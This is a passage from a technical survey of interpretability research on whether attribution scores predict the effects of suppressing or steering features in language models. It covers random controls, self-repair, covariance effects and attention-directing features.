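Losing the right answer after suppressing a feature is weak evidence that the model needed that feature if suppressing unrelated features would have had the same result. Birardi and Paulo's experiments show how common this can be. They used short test prompts to sort Gemma-2-2B's features into labeled groups, such as "Texas" and "say Austin". To swap one answer for another, they suppressed the groups for the original answer and amplified those for the new one by a default factor of 20. For example, on a prompt about Texas, they might try to replace Austin with the capital of another state.

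For each swap, they repeated the intervention with random features from outside the labeled groups. These matched the original features in number and in spread over layers. The results at the default settings were:

| Task | Source answer lost, labeled | Source answer lost, random | Target answer produced, labeled | Target answer produced, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
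| Authors of books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Painters | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

In three of the four tasks, the random features removed the source answer 23 to 37 percentage points more often than the labeled features did. Only the labeled features produced the target answer with any regularity. Birardi and Paulo argue that enough disruption will remove an answer whatever the features represent, but that producing a particular new answer requires features that represent it.

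A margin against a named rival doesn't solve this problem. The target's logit overtook the source's at some point in the output in 69% to 89% of the random interventions, depending on the task, compared with about 97% or 98% of the labeled interventions. An intervention that lowers both logits, but lowers the source's more, can reverse their order without bringing the model any closer to giving the target as its answer.

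These interventions changed between 130 and 282 features at once in a sample of ten swaps between states, far more than the suppression of a single feature. By contrast, intervening on random neurons in Yavuz's test left the margin unchanged. The strength of the evidence from a lost answer therefore depends on the size of the intervention, and researchers can judge it only by applying the same intervention to random features.

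Too strong an intervention can also break the output instead of changing it meaningfully. The default factor of 20 was often too high, and most successful swaps used factors near 2.4 or 6.9. In swaps that should have produced Oklahoma City, a factor of 20 typically made the output begin with a meaningless token. Lowering the factor to 5 made 37 of 42 such swaps succeed. A test that checked only whether the source answer disappeared would have counted the failures at 20 as successes.

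### When a zero result comes from the test

A test can also miss an effect that exists. In July 2026, Bal described a case caused by steering in the wrong direction. The audit matched each known feature of the toy model to the dictionary entry with the most similar direction, but it ignored sign, so an entry pointing exactly the opposite way counted as a perfect match. Bal then forced the matched entry on in inputs that lacked the feature and measured how much the feature's output rose.

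In one test model, the matching entry pointed the opposite way, but the first version of the software assumed it pointed the same way. Steering therefore pushed the output downward. The model's final step turns negative values into zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0. Bal added a permanent check to the software that the same test gives a positive effect with the correct sign. Users now also have to state the sign whenever they steer a feature.

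In the ablation tests, an effect could also be exactly zero because the entry was already inactive. In a deliberately degraded autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matched entries had no effect when Bal zeroed them, and none of the 17 had been active on any of the 500 inputs that contained its feature. The rate varied a good deal between training runs. After retraining under fixed computing settings, Bal found the problem in 3 of the 18 entries that closely matched a feature.

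Some of these entries still worked for steering. For the entry with the 310-fold effect, ablating the same feature did nothing, because that feature never activated it. Finding no effect in one test therefore doesn't predict finding none in the other.

These results come from one researcher's toy models, and the rates probably don't carry over to language models. A check on GPT-2 small found one inactive entry among seven matches. Still, the same errors can occur in language models. A feature in an attribution graph is active on the prompt the graph describes but may be inactive on a reworded version. Later features also stop responding once their activations reach zero, so pushing them further down may have no visible effect.

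### Controls for a single-feature test

Researchers should first confirm that the feature is active at the chosen position and that the intervention changes its activation in the intended direction. They should also run the same code on a case with a known effect. If that case shows no effect either, the code is faulty.

They also need an unmodified run in the same batch, because numerical error alone can move the margin. When Yavuz repeated the same interventions in low-precision arithmetic under different computing settings, the largest discrepancy was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model. Low precision was too coarse to measure the effects of single neurons on the capital questions, so Yavuz reran that study at higher precision.

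A test of one feature should also be compared with suppressing random single features, one at a time, from the same layer and with similar activations, at the same position, strength and layer range. The tested feature should have a clearly larger effect than nearly all of them. Yavuz used one random group per question, and Birardi and Paulo used three per swap, which are too few to show much about how random results vary in an individual case.

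Yavuz's capital neurons easily passed a random control, so the test also needs to replace the feature's activation with activations from other prompts, some that share the task and some that don't. If the model still gives the answer with activations from the same task but not with those from unrelated text, the feature probably supports the task in general rather than this particular answer.

Researchers should report the result with the feature set to zero as well as at any negative multiple, and check what the model writes in place of the right answer. Writing "Sacramento" instead of "Austin" suggests that the intervention changed which state the model was using, while a meaningless token suggests that it broke the computation.

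Choosing the feature, strength and layers on the same prompts used for the final test can bias the result. Yavuz wrote down the definitions and decision rules before each step, chose the neurons on one wording of each question and tested them on other wordings. Yavuz also listed the changes made after seeing data, including lowering the threshold for an effective subset after no subset had reached the original one.

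Even with all these controls, a small effect doesn't prove that the feature contributed little, because later parts of the model may make up for its removal (self-repair).

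## How well does attribution predict the effect of suppression?

Attribution takes much less compute than suppression, so several groups have compared the two to find out how far attribution scores can be trusted. Their results depend on what the scores are used to predict. Scores can rank features almost correctly and still be wrong about the size or direction of an effect, or about whether suppression changes the model's answer.

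### Gradient estimates and exact patching

Early comparisons tested whether gradient estimates match the measured effects of the interventions they approximate. Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate for most features of their small model, Pythia-70M, but too low in the first layer's MLP and the first few layers of the residual stream. Nearly the whole model comes after these features, which probably gives a linear approximation more chances to go wrong.

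The estimates were also good at finding features that mattered together. When Marks and colleagues replaced just a few of the features in a circuit with their average activations, the model lost its ability to choose the right verb form. They had to replace hundreds of neurons picked by the same method to get the same effect. This shows that the ranking found important features, but not that any one of them was necessary.

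In *AtP\** (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues studied false negatives, which are components with a large patching effect but a small estimated effect. Nanda considered these errors the most serious. Kramár and colleagues traced many of them to two causes.

Gradient-based attribution can greatly underestimate an effect when attention is saturated. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens with scores of 10 and 0. The softmax function gives the first token 99.995% of the attention, and a small change in its score makes almost no difference. If patching lowers that score from 10 to −10, the gradient predicts that the token's share will fall by about 0.09 percentage points, but it actually falls to almost zero.

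The other cause is cancellation. Suppose that, according to the gradient, a component raises the output by 2 logits directly and lowers it by 2 through a later component, so the estimated total is zero. If the later component responds less than the gradient predicts and lowers the output by only 1.5, the true total is 0.5, and a moderate error on one path has caused the estimate to miss the whole effect.

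AtP\* corrects for saturation by recomputing the softmax with the patched values. It exposes cancellation by repeating the backward pass, blocking the gradient through one layer each time. Even without these corrections, attribution patching did better than the other fast methods Kramár and colleagues tried, but they tested attention components and neurons, not dictionary features. Attribution graphs avoid the saturation error by freezing attention.

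### Influence and ablation

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether influence, the score they use to prune their graphs, predicts the effect of ablating a feature. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. They compared these effects with three scores: each feature's influence, the weight of its direct edge to the output, and its activation.

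Influence predicted the effects of suppression best, followed by direct edge weight and then activation. This ranking supports counting indirect paths as well as direct ones. The correlations were between the logarithms of the scores and effects, so they show whether features with much larger scores have much larger effects, but not whether a given score corresponds to a given change in logits.

In a second test, Ameisen and colleagues used influence to predict the effect of one feature on another. They ablated each feature in a graph and recorded the relative change in the activations of later features. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between influence and this change was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of feature pairs were identical. In the three graphs they plotted, few pairs had a large influence and no effect, or a small influence and a large effect.

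The figure of 0.72 is probably higher than it would be in an unrestricted test. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention frozen and held MLP outputs fixed from the ablated feature's layer to two layers later, which makes agreement with the graph more likely. The figure also describes the effect of suppression on later features, not on the model's answer.

The researchers also made the same changes in the real model and in the local replacement model, from which the graph is built. One layer later, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over the following layers, much more in size than in direction. Errors in size matter for predicting flips, because whether a margin falls below zero depends on the size of the change.

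In the acronym example from the previous section, the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" contains a group called "say _A", which promotes an A as the second letter. Setting this group to −1 times its activation had only a minor effect on the logit of "DAG", but setting it to −5 times had a clear effect. Ameisen and colleagues explain this partly from the graph, because the group has only one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and works through another group. The graph helps explain why some groups need stronger suppression than others, but the researchers still had to find the necessary strength by experiment.

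Like influence, KL divergence doesn't show whether a feature helps the right answer. If ablating one feature raises the probability of the right answer from 60% to 80%, and ablating another lowers it from 60% to 40%, the two features have similar KL scores. Both are important by this measure, but only the second could be necessary.

### Highly ranked features that oppose the task

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, has real examples of features whose high rank is little evidence of what they do. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small and traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". A sensible completion gives a year later than 1711. Earlier research had found neurons in this model that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, so the researchers could compare their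 features with a known mechanism.

They ranked features by the size of their attribution to each of the ten most likely tokens. They then varied the starting year and calculated how much each feature promoted or suppressed every possible ending year. The most influential features generally promoted large numbers, as expected, but the effects of some depended little on the starting year. For example, the top feature for the answer "18" could promote "62" even when the war began in 1790.

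Another feature, ranked 14th out of 137, worked in the opposite direction, promoting small numbers and suppressing large ones. Removing it should make 1760 more likely but might make 1718 less likely, so its effect on the task depends on which later year counts as the answer. For "20", the feature ranked sixth out of 146 promoted even numbers when the starting year was odd, which has no obvious connection with choosing a later year.

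Goodfire didn't ablate or steer any of these features, so the replication doesn't test whether their attribution ranks predict the effects of suppression. It does support the claim that attribution finds features related to a task. Goodfire also selected the features using a single prompt and suggests that averaging over several prompts might remove some of the distracting ones.

### Features that are active when the answer appears

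Activation was the weakest predictor in Ameisen and colleagues' test, but many researchers still choose features that are more active when a model shows some behavior. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines how much this kind of evidence can establish about an intervention.

The quantity they want to predict is the average first-order effect of an intervention:

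α = average over prompts of (change in activations · gradient of the output)

The output is the log probability of the right answer. Setting one feature to zero subtracts its activation times its decoder direction. α is therefore the activation-times-gradient score from earlier, averaged over prompts and with its sign reversed. A negative α means that setting the feature to zero should make the right answer less likely.

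Guo and colleagues prove that observations of activations and outputs generally can't determine α. For example, suppose two features always have the same activation, and the output rises with it. The observations would be identical whether the output depended on the first feature, the second or both, but steering the first feature alone would change the output only if the output depended on that feature. More prompts help only if they include some on which the two features differ. The gradient can distinguish these cases because it comes from the model's own computation.

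Guo and colleagues measure the difference with a linear probe, a straight line fitted over many prompts. It predicts the output from how strongly the activations at the last token point along the feature's direction. For the two identical features, the slope for the first is positive even if the output depends only on the second, so reading the slope as the effect of steering the feature could mislead a researcher.

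A probe can also be wrong because the output is a nonlinear function of the activation. If the activation is either −1 or 1 and the output is its cube, a line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the gradient at both points is 3. Ablation has a third source of error because its size varies from prompt to prompt.

### Average activation and covariance

For a feature at one position, Guo and colleagues show that the attribution of zero ablation has two parts:

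α = −(mean activation × mean gradient) − covariance of activation and gradient

The covariance is positive if the gradient tends to be higher on prompts where the feature is more active, and negative if it tends to be lower. For a feature active at several positions, the total is the sum of both parts over those positions. Replacing the activation with a fixed average instead of zero changes the first part but not the covariance.

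For example, a feature might be active on only one of ten prompts, with an activation of 10. Its gradient is 0.5 on that prompt and −0.1 on each of the other nine. The mean activation is 1 and the mean gradient is −0.04, so the first part is +0.04, which suggests that ablation would slightly help the right answer. But ablation does nothing on the nine prompts where the feature is inactive. On the tenth, the predicted change is −10 × 0.5 = −5, or −0.5 averaged over all ten prompts. The covariance part is −0.54, which makes the total negative even though the first part is positive.

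This happens often with dictionary features because most of them are rarely active. Guo and colleagues studied four models, each with a sparse autoencoder at one layer, on tasks such as naming capitals, languages and the results of sums. The covariance part was larger than the mean part in 52% of feature-task pairs in GPT-2, 34% and 39% in two Gemma 2 models, and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. Including the covariance reversed the sign in 26% of pairs in GPT-2, 17% and 18% in the Gemma models, and 4% in Llama.

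Multiplying activation by gradient on each prompt before averaging gives better predictions. Guo and colleagues tested this by predicting real ablations from a feature's activation on the prompt and the average gradient from similar prompts, instead of the prompt's own gradient. The average error roughly doubled in GPT-2, nearly quadrupled in Llama, and rose by between 10% and 20% in the Gemma models.

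The formula covers only first-order effects, so even the correct average can differ from the actual effect of ablation. In one of the paper's examples, the activation is 0 or 2 with equal probability and the output is a quarter of its square. The attribution of zero ablation is −1. The output falls from 1 to 0 on half the inputs and stays at 0 on the rest, so the average change is −0.5, which is exactly what the probe predicts. Gradients predict the effect of ablation better than the probe does in the language models that Guo and colleagues tested, but no theorem guarantees this for large interventions.

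### What probes miss in real models

For features selected by a statistical importance test called FDFI, the median attribution was 3% to 5% as large as the probe's slope. Guo and colleagues also made small steering changes to features chosen for their large slopes. The slopes were typically about 130 to 400 times the measured effect, and 21% to 50% of them had the wrong sign, depending on the model.

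Some of the errors arise because the probe reads only the last token, while many features are active earlier in the prompt. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a noticeable attribution for ablation, but the probe predicted an effect of zero or almost zero. Almost none of these features were ever active at the last token. Averaging over all positions fixed most of these near-zero predictions, but the predictions remained several times too large.

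Guo and colleagues then ablated single features and compared the change on each prompt with the two predictions:

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The sign percentages leave out ablations that had no effect. They also count a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe does worse than a coin toss because its errors are largely predictions of no change. The gradient gets the direction right at least nine times in ten, which is impressive for an estimate that takes so little compute. It predicts the size of the change less consistently. In the Gemma models, a correlation of 0.6 leaves almost two-thirds of the variation unexplained, so a researcher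 would often know which way the output would move but not by how much. The Llama results rest on only 23 combinations of feature and task.

### How far the approximation holds

The gradient predicted effects best when interventions were very small. Guo and colleagues steered features by a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction. The attribution had the right sign in all 380 cases, and the median ratio of measured to predicted effect was between 1.000 and 1.001. This confirms that the calculation is correct, but the steering typically changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1%, far too little to test whether the model needs a feature.

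They next added an amount equal to the feature's largest activation on the test prompts. For the features selected by FDFI, the attribution still had the right sign in about 95% to 98% of cases. It differed from the measured effect by more than half of the attribution's value in 4% to 24% of cases, depending on the model. When they added five times as much, the difference was this large in 65% to 74% of cases.

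Attribution also ranked features less accurately as steering grew stronger. For the 28 combinations of model and task with at least two selected features, Guo and colleagues checked whether attribution ranked first the feature with the largest steering response. It did so in all 28 with steering of one standard deviation, in 16 with steering of one maximum activation, and in 5 with five times the maximum. Random guessing would give about 3. Suppressing a feature to a strongly negative multiple also takes it well outside its normal range, so a ranking by gradients may not hold there either.

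At ordinary strengths, attribution chooses features better than methods that need less computation. Guo and colleagues used one set of prompts to choose up to ten features per task, then ablated them together on other prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than sets chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by probe slope in all 28 combinations. On average, the attribution sets moved the log probability of the answer by between 0.31 and 2.2 standard deviations, while the probe slope sets never moved it by more than 0.03.

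Attribution's advantage over other methods was less certain. It did better than a simple difference in average activation in 24 of the 28 combinations, but this result wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. It did better than FDFI in 23, but FDFI had the larger average effect in Gemma-2-2B, and the overall difference could be due to the choice of tasks. Unlike the other methods, attribution also selected features whose predicted effects added up in one direction, so some of the effects in the other methods' sets may have canceled out.

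### Two features for "green"

A feature's effect is also hard to guess from its description. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and the tokens it promotes most directly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features for which this method fails. Claude was asked to answer the question "What is the color of grass?" in one word. Both features activated on the same token in similar middle layers, promoted words for "green", and responded to computer code about the color.

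Inhibiting Feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting Feature A did not change it. The researchers found a likely explanation in the later features each one connects to. Feature A connects to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colors in software. Feature B connects to features for naming colors in different languages, including one that promotes the word "green".

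Feature A made no difference to one question about green, but if it is about hex codes, it should matter for a question about them. The researchers asked for the hex value of green, and the model correctly gave 00FF00. When they pushed Feature A below zero, the answer changed to 0000FF, the code for blue.

To find a feature's connections, the researchers used a measure that Ameisen and colleagues had introduced under the name TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution). It starts with the fixed weight between a source feature and a target feature, which can be large even if the two are never active together. To correct for this, TWERA multiplies the weight by the average activation of the source, counting each token in proportion to the activation of the target:

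TWERA = V × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

Here V is the fixed weight, a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and the target, and E is an average over a large body of text. Suppose that in 100 tokens, a target activates at 1 on ten tokens, and the source activates at 3 on eight of those ten. The weighted average is 0.24/0.10 = 2.4. If V is 2, TWERA is 4.8. A second target with a V of 5 scores zero if it is never active on the same token as the source.

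Ameisen and colleagues found that this correction gave high scores to some pairs with tiny fixed weights because they were so often active together. It also handles inhibition badly, since a source that switches its target off is seldom active at the same time as the target. It covers only connections through the residual stream at one position, leaving out attention.

### A test on ten groups of similar features

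Anthropic's researchers then tested whether downstream connections help predict which feature will change an answer. They collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt when they pushed it below zero. For the prompt "What is the color of a sapphire?", one feature was about naming the color blue, another about the red-green-blue system and a third about colors in general. Inhibiting the first changed the answer from "blue" to "red", while inhibiting the others did not change it.

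They gave Claude Opus 4.7 different information about the candidates and asked it to rank them from most to least likely to have an effect. They placed the right feature in each position twice so that the order of presentation wouldn't affect the result. The score is the right feature's rank minus one, divided by the number of candidates minus one. A perfect score is 0, and random ranking would average 0.5.

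| Information given for each feature | Average normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Activating passages | 0.457 |
| Activating passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating passages and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Downstream features helped more than the list of promoted tokens did, but the improvement was modest. In a group of five, guessing would give an average rank of 3, while a score of 0.457 means an average rank of about 2.8 and a score of 0.355 means about 2.4.

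Anthropic asks readers to treat results like these as preliminary. Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers built each group to contain exactly one feature with an effect, which a researcher starting from a real graph couldn't assume. The test also doesn't measure how well attribution weights would have predicted the effects, because Opus didn't receive them. TWERA describes a feature's connections over a large body of text, whereas an attribution weight applies to one prompt. The researchers also used negative steering, so the changed answers don't establish that the model needs these features.

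### Average effects and single flips

Most of these experiments test how well attribution predicts the size, direction or order of effects. Predicting whether ablating one feature flips one answer is a different task, even with accurate attributions. A feature's average effect doesn't determine how many answers flip. Suppose that ablating a feature has no effect on 98 prompts and lowers the margin by 5 on the other two. The average drop is only 0.1, but both answers flip if their margins were below 5. Ablating another feature might lower the margin by 1 on every prompt, which is ten times the average drop, and flip no answers if every margin was above 1.

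An attribution calculated for the prompt itself avoids this problem, but how accurate it has to be depends on how close the predicted drop is to the margin. With a margin of 2.5 and a predicted drop of 0.3, the true drop could be eight times as large without changing the answer. With a predicted drop of 2.2, a true drop 15% larger would change it. Attribution can therefore reliably rule out most features, but be unreliable for the few whose predicted drop is close to the margin.

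One of Guo and colleagues' examples shows accurate predictions without a flip. Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 35%. Zeroing the feature that FDFI ranked first left the probability almost unchanged. Zeroing the feature that it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 40%. The gradient had predicted an increase of 0.22 standard deviations in log probability, close to the measured 0.20. The second feature had the larger effect because it was working against the right answer, and neither ablation changed the model's first choice. (Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, by a rule that favored attribution.)

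Flips are also so rare that a poor predictor can look accurate. When Guo and colleagues steered the FDFI features of Gemma-2-9B by one maximum activation, the first token of the answer changed in about 5% of cases, so predicting "no flip" every time would have been right about 95% of the time. A useful test therefore has to measure what share of predicted flips occurred and what share of actual flips the method predicted. Steering by five maximum activations caused flips in 30% to 68% of cases, depending on the model, but attribution was then badly wrong about the size of most effects.

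For a necessity count, attribution is therefore most useful for deciding which features to suppress first. Researchers also need to test a random sample of low-scoring features to find out how many necessary features are ranked low. Kramár and colleagues provide a statistical method for this that puts an upper bound on the probability that important components remain untested.

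## Why can a feature with high attribution be dispensable?

A toy model helps separate the possible causes. Feature A adds 3 to its margin, feature B adds 2.5, feature C adds 0.1, and a feature that favors the rival answer subtracts 1, for a total of 4.6. For now, each feature acts directly on the output, and its attribution weight equals its true contribution.

| Features suppressed | Margin left | Answer |
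|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | Correct |
| A | 1.6 | Correct |
| B | 2.1 | Correct |
| C | 4.5 | Correct |
| A and B | −0.9 | Flips |

Feature A has the largest weight, but the model answers correctly without it. The attribution was accurate, because the margin dropped by the predicted 3. A is dispensable because the remaining contributions add up to 1.6.

But two routes to the same answer aren't always interchangeable. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that one route works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. When they set the features for a number ending in 6 to the opposite of their normal activation, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The size routes kept working, but they presumably support 98 about as well as 95, so they add little to the margin between the two.

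### Self-repair

Now suppose that a later feature, D, adds 2 to the margin whenever A is missing. Suppressing A leaves a margin of 4.6 − 3 + 2 = 3.6, so the measured effect of A is 1 instead of 3. Even suppressing A and B together no longer flips the answer, because D keeps the margin at 1.1.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this kind of compensation by comparing two changes:

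self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the component's direct effect

A component's direct effect is the part of its contribution to the logit that doesn't pass through later components. If A acts only on the correct answer's logit, removing A changes the direct effect by −3 and the logit by −1, so the self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2.

The first known example came from GPT-2 small and the name-completion task described earlier. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowered the average margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight later heads, called backup name movers, roughly tripled their combined direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68.

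An increase like this doesn't prove that the backups preserved the answer. To check, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again while freezing the backups at their original outputs, and the margin fell by another 0.57. If the backups hadn't responded, removing the name movers would have lowered the margin by about 0.85 instead of 0.28.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this circuit to two other heads that normally lower the right name's score. They lower it less when the name movers are removed, which raises the margin without any head taking over the name movers' function.

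McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when a model recalled facts, ablating one whole attention layer caused another to make up for part of the loss. They also found that late MLPs normally lowered the logit of the most likely token. The compensation surprised them because it also appeared in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so it would be an obvious reason for a model to learn to cope with missing parts.

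Later work showed that self-repair is common but irregular. Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of individual heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of one narrow task. For many heads in later layers, this changed the logit less than the head's direct effect predicted. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the original direct effect, so removing the head helped the model. Researchers therefore can't correct a suppression result for self-repair with a standard percentage.

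### Repair by normalization

Some of this repair comes from the normalization of the final residual stream, not from later heads or neurons. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides it by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes the remaining contributions 2% larger. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79. The head's measured effect is then 0.21, less than half its direct effect of 0.5.

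Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, they examined the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects. Replacing the head's output with one from other text reduced the normalization divisor on 91% of these tokens, and setting the output to zero reduced it on all of them.

This kind of repair matters much less for necessity than you might expect from the 30%. The final division scales both answers' logits by the same factor, so it can't change which is larger. In the toy example, it would change the margin without A from 1.6 to 1.63. Without A and B, it would change the margin from −0.9 to −0.92, and the answer would still flip. Researchers who measure single logits may therefore see a lot of repair that doesn't affect whether the answer flips.

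### Do backup features switch on?

D could compensate for A in two ways. It could be a backup that stays inactive until A is nearly gone. Or it could respond in proportion to any reduction in A. In that case, D would receive a constant input of +2 from elsewhere in the model and an input of −2 from A. The two inputs cancel while A is fully active, and suppressing A leaves the +2.

Halving A's activation distinguishes these possibilities. A then adds 1.5 instead of 3. The margin drops by 0.5 if D responds proportionally and adds 1, but by 1.5 if D stays dormant and adds nothing.

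*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports experiments of this kind on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers shifted these neurons' activations in steps from their values on one statement toward their values on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and measured how the contributions of other components changed.

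Most contributions changed linearly. A line fitted to three of the steps predicted two intermediate steps with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of the 81 components that the neurons could affect, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the neurons' effect. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the verdict's margin by 2.1 in the unmodified model and raised it by 3.9 once the original signal had been strongly reversed.

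Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the apparent response to damage is the release of opposition that was already present before the damage. In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted this pattern, and all seven were opposing heads. Gong and colleagues' results are compatible with this conclusion, because the backup heads already made a positive contribution in the intact model, and that contribution grew as more name movers were removed.

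The evidence is narrower than the conclusion because most of it comes from one task, and the researchers chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The straight line also held only between the two natural activations, and setting a neuron to zero can go far beyond that range. If a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on the false version, setting it to zero changes it by 6, three times the natural difference of 2.

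If D responds in proportion to A, a gradient that follows every path gives A a score of 3 − 2 = 1, which is the measured effect. The direct edge still gives 3, and influence counts both paths toward A's importance because it ignores signs. If D is dormant, the gradient through it is zero, so the gradient also gives A a score of 3. D is also missing from the attribution graph because it is inactive.

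Gong and colleagues prove that some backups can't be identified from measurements of the intact model alone. A dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in that model, and differ only after another component is removed. In GPT-2, the best score calculated from the intact model ranked a random backup above a random other head 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A score based on how much each head's ablation effect grew after the name movers were removed did so 94% of the time.

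### Support for every answer at once

Another feature, E, adds 4 to the logit of every candidate answer. It has a larger weight than A for the correct answer's logit but zero weight for the margin. Suppressing E leaves the margin unchanged because both answers lose 4.

In the attribution graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, Ameisen and colleagues found that "say a sport" features promote basketball, football and other sports. A separate path from "Michael Jordan" promotes basketball and works against football. Suppressing the earlier "sport" features had a large effect on the logit of "basketball", but that logit alone can't show whether the features help the model choose basketball over football.

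Measuring each logit relative to the vocabulary average barely helps, because E boosts only the plausible answers. If there are 50 of them in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, E raises the average by 0.004, so its weight is still 3.996.

E may still be necessary to keep the correct answer's logit above those of other tokens. Suppose a token that isn't a candidate answer has a logit 3 below the correct answer's. Suppressing E lowers the correct answer's logit by 4 and doesn't change the other token's, so the other token's logit ends up 1 higher.

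### Paths the real model doesn't use

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, which can reach the right output through different steps than the real model. Suppose the graph gives feature A a weight of 3, but 2 of this passes through a connection that exists only in the replacement model. Suppressing A in the real model then lowers the margin by 1, the same drop we would see if the connection were real and a later feature made up for the other 2.

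Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they built one graph with a separate transcoder for each layer and another with a cross-layer transcoder. The per-layer graph contained a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. It also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph attributed all the Copenhagen steps to features in the first layer.

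The shorter path is easier to read, but if the real model rebuilds the Copenhagen signal layer by layer, the graph credits first-layer features with work that later layers do. Suppressing one of those features might then have less effect than its weight suggests, because later layers could rebuild the signal from other sources. The researchers don't know how much the real model works this way, so the example shows only that two dictionaries that look accurate can give different paths.

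A graph can also show the right path but the wrong strength. The errors described earlier in the size of the replacement model's responses were worse with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect frozen normalization is the reason, since the real model rescales its residual stream after each change.

### Telling the four causes apart

All four causes can leave the answer unchanged, but a few measurements distinguish them. In the toy model they would give these results:

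| Cause | Attribution to the answer's logit | Drop in that logit | Drop in the margin | Drop in the margin with D frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough support from other features (A) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Self-repair (A) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Support for every answer (E) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Unused path (A) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the freezing test that Gong and colleagues used on the backup heads. Researchers should freeze only the features that appear to compensate, because freezing every later feature would also block the real paths by which A affects the answer. They should also freeze random features for comparison. In GPT-2, freezing eight random heads lowered the margin by 0.27 on average, but the results varied so much that some random sets must have mattered far more than others.

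If freezing the features suspected of compensating doesn't restore the predicted effect, researchers can test the path itself. For a path from feature A through a later feature to the output, they can suppress A in the real model, leaving the layers in between free to respond, and check whether the later feature's activation falls as the graph predicts. An unknown compensating feature can still make a path look unused, so concluding that a path is unused is always less secure than concluding that a feature compensates because freezing it restores the effect.

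### Features that direct attention

Attribution can also give a low weight to a necessary feature. Suppose C adds only 0.1 to the margin directly, but also makes an attention head read from the token that activates A and B. Suppressing C then removes the input to both features and leaves only the rival's −1, so the margin falls from 4.6 to −1.0 and the answer flips. An attribution graph with frozen attention still gives C a weight of 0.1.

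A suppression test with frozen attention would also give 0.1, so both methods would give the same wrong answer. To find effects like C's, researchers should suppress the feature twice, once with attention frozen and once with attention free to change. In the toy model, the margin drops by 0.1 in the first test and by 5.6 in the second, and the difference is due to the change in attention.

Real graphs have gaps where one would expect such effects. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence on "DAG", and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. They also traced the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word.

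Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed query-key attribution to fill this gap. An attention head compares a query, computed at the position receiving information, with a key from each position it could read. Each comparison gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares of attention. If features describe both positions, the score is a sum over pairs:

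score = Σ (query feature's activation × key feature's activation × weight of the pair) + remaining terms

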